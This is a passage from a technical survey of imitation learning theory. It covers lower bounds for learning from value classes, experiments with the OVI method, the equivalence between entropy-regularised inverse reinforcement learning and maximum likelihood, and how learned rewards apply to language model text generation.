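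Viano and colleagues also proved that a small value class is not enough if the learner cannot query the expert. Suppose an expert always takes the left of two equally good doors, so the demonstrations never show what to do behind the right one. A policy computed from the expert's values has to treat the doors alike, so it goes right half the time. If two candidate value functions disagree about the correct action there, the policy may choose wrongly on half of those visits, for an average loss of one quarter. More demonstrations do not help, but asking the expert once what to do behind the right door would reveal the correct action.

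That failure applies to policies computed from value functions. Viano and colleagues prove that on some two-step tasks, any offline algorithm needs on the order of $|S|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, even with only two candidate value functions. Some offline methods avoid this problem if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the states well enough, but Viano and colleagues do not consider these conditions easy to satisfy in practice.

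Even with interaction, a small reward class does not guarantee efficient learning. In another family of two-step tasks, the learner knows the exact reward, but the action that leads to the rewarding state may depend on the starting point. The learner can find the right action by trying actions or by asking the expert, but either way it needs on the order of $|S|/\varepsilon$ rounds. With 1,000 states and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 100,000 rounds if the constant is 1. This is why methods such as OPT-AIL and MB-AIL also need assumptions about value functions or transitions.

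These results do not settle whether a small class containing the expert's values is enough for a learner that can practise but has only a fixed set of demonstrations. OVI's guarantee depends on querying the expert, and the lower bounds for value classes assume the learner cannot practise.

The experiments used four simulated control tasks to test whether smaller networks benefit from learning values. The expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Offline methods received ten demonstrations, and interactive methods received ten rounds of expert labels. With 64 neurons per layer, behavioural cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their scores fell as the networks shrank. OVI performed best across the range of widths and still did well with two neurons per layer.

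This agrees with the theory, although width is only a rough measure of what a network can represent, and the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all time steps. In a separate artificial task with many optimal policies, OVI approached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger did. Its trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they were at the start, so it was not succeeding by copying actions.

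### When inverse reinforcement learning is maximum likelihood

Cloning and reward learning are sometimes the same estimation problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied the entropy-regularised objective behind maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL. For a reward $r$, let $J^*(r)$ be the maximum over policies of expected total reward plus $\beta$ times entropy, and let $\pi_r$ be the policy that achieves it. Inverse reinforcement learning picks the reward that minimises $J^*(r)$ minus the average total reward of the demonstrations. Cloning instead picks the reward whose policy $\pi_r$ makes the demonstrations most likely.

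For any single trajectory, the two losses satisfy

$$-\beta\sum_{t=1}^H\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)=J^*(r)-\sum_{t=1}^H r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{t=1}^H\Big(V_r(s_t)-\mathbb E[V_r(s_t)\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}]\Big),$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the best achievable reward plus entropy from state $s$ onwards. For $t=1$, the expectation is over starting states. The last sum measures luck: it is positive if the trajectory happened to reach better states than expected. Its average over all the expert's possible trajectories is zero, so with unlimited data both methods choose the same reward.

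With finite data, good and bad luck in the starting states and transitions may not cancel, so the methods can disagree. They agree if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, because the luck term is then always zero. With random transitions, the inverse reinforcement learning objective is easier to optimise because it is convex in the reward, while the likelihood generally is not. However, it may use the data less efficiently.

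The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Any policy $\pi$ with positive, bounded action probabilities is optimal, given the entropy bonus, for the reward $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Cloning over a class of such policies is therefore inverse reinforcement learning over the corresponding class of rewards, even when transitions are random. IQ-Learn's objective similarly reduces to cloning when its penalty on rewards is removed.

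For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. This assumes that the class contains the expert's reward, that different weights lead to different behaviour, and that $N$ is large enough. If transitions are also deterministic, classical theory puts the divergence at about $d/(2N)$, or 0.005 for ten features and 1,000 demonstrations. If no reward in the class explains the expert, a fixed error remains, and only the error above it falls as $1/N$. In the deterministic case, a lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

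The reward gap can still fall more slowly. An expert who maximises reward plus entropy has a stochastic policy, so Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts applies. Its main term is $\sqrt{6\sigma^2D^2}$, where the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ is at most the KL divergence. With $\sigma^2=100$ and a divergence of 0.005, this term is about 1.7. Halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

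Cloning achieves the same $d/N$ rate if the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities are linear in $d$ features, apart from a normalising term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when the policy is simple. They leave computation out of this comparison and report no experiments.

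### Learned rewards for text generation

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and choosing a token adds it to the end, so the transitions are deterministic and known. Prompts still vary, but this adds no randomness if the learner computes $J^*$ as an average over the prompts in its own dataset. Entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning is then the same as maximum likelihood over the policies that its reward class can produce.

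If the class contains every bounded reward on states and tokens, it can produce every policy with positive, bounded probabilities, so the method becomes ordinary next-token training with an unrestricted model. Under this objective, a learned reward can use the demonstrations more efficiently than next-token training only if something restricts the reward, such as a smaller class or a regulariser.

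Foster and colleagues tested behavioural cloning on a simple text task, in which a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The imitator did worse as the required completion grew from 10 to 40 symbols, even though it used the same parameters at every position. The size of the expert's weights also grew with length, which suggests that longer completions needed a larger policy class. Errors can grow with length even when transitions are deterministic, if the task becomes harder to represent.

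Several groups have trained language models with learned rewards or values. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts inverse soft Q-learning to text, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to reason from demonstrations without a program that checks the answers. Viano and colleagues group such methods with IQ-Learn because all of them use learned rewards or values to improve a policy.

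OVI's theoretical contribution for text is computational. Joshi and colleagues (2026) treated a complete response as one action and learned a reward for it from correct demonstrations. This needs only a small reward class, but each update has to find the highest-scoring response. For 20-token responses from a 50,000-token vocabulary, there are about $10^{94}$ candidates. OVI instead chooses one token at a time, so it compares 50,000 options at each of 20 positions.

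In return, OVI needs a class that contains the expert's value for every partial response, and an expert that can continue the learner's own text. Both requirements have counterparts in current practice. *Process reward models* score the intermediate steps of a solution, and *on-policy distillation* trains a small model on its own outputs with feedback from a larger one.

Other work from 2026 suggests that interacting with the expert can help even without a learned reward. Viano and colleagues report that Sriraman and colleagues proved that when some of the expert's recorded actions come from a different policy, offline methods that copy actions can need exponentially many samples, while a learner that queries the expert avoids this. Zhang, Gai and colleagues found that on-policy distillation can produce students that are about as accurate as their teacher but choose very different tokens.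 Viano and colleagues expect learned values to help most when the student is much smaller than the teacher, but they have tested OVI only on control tasks, not on language models.
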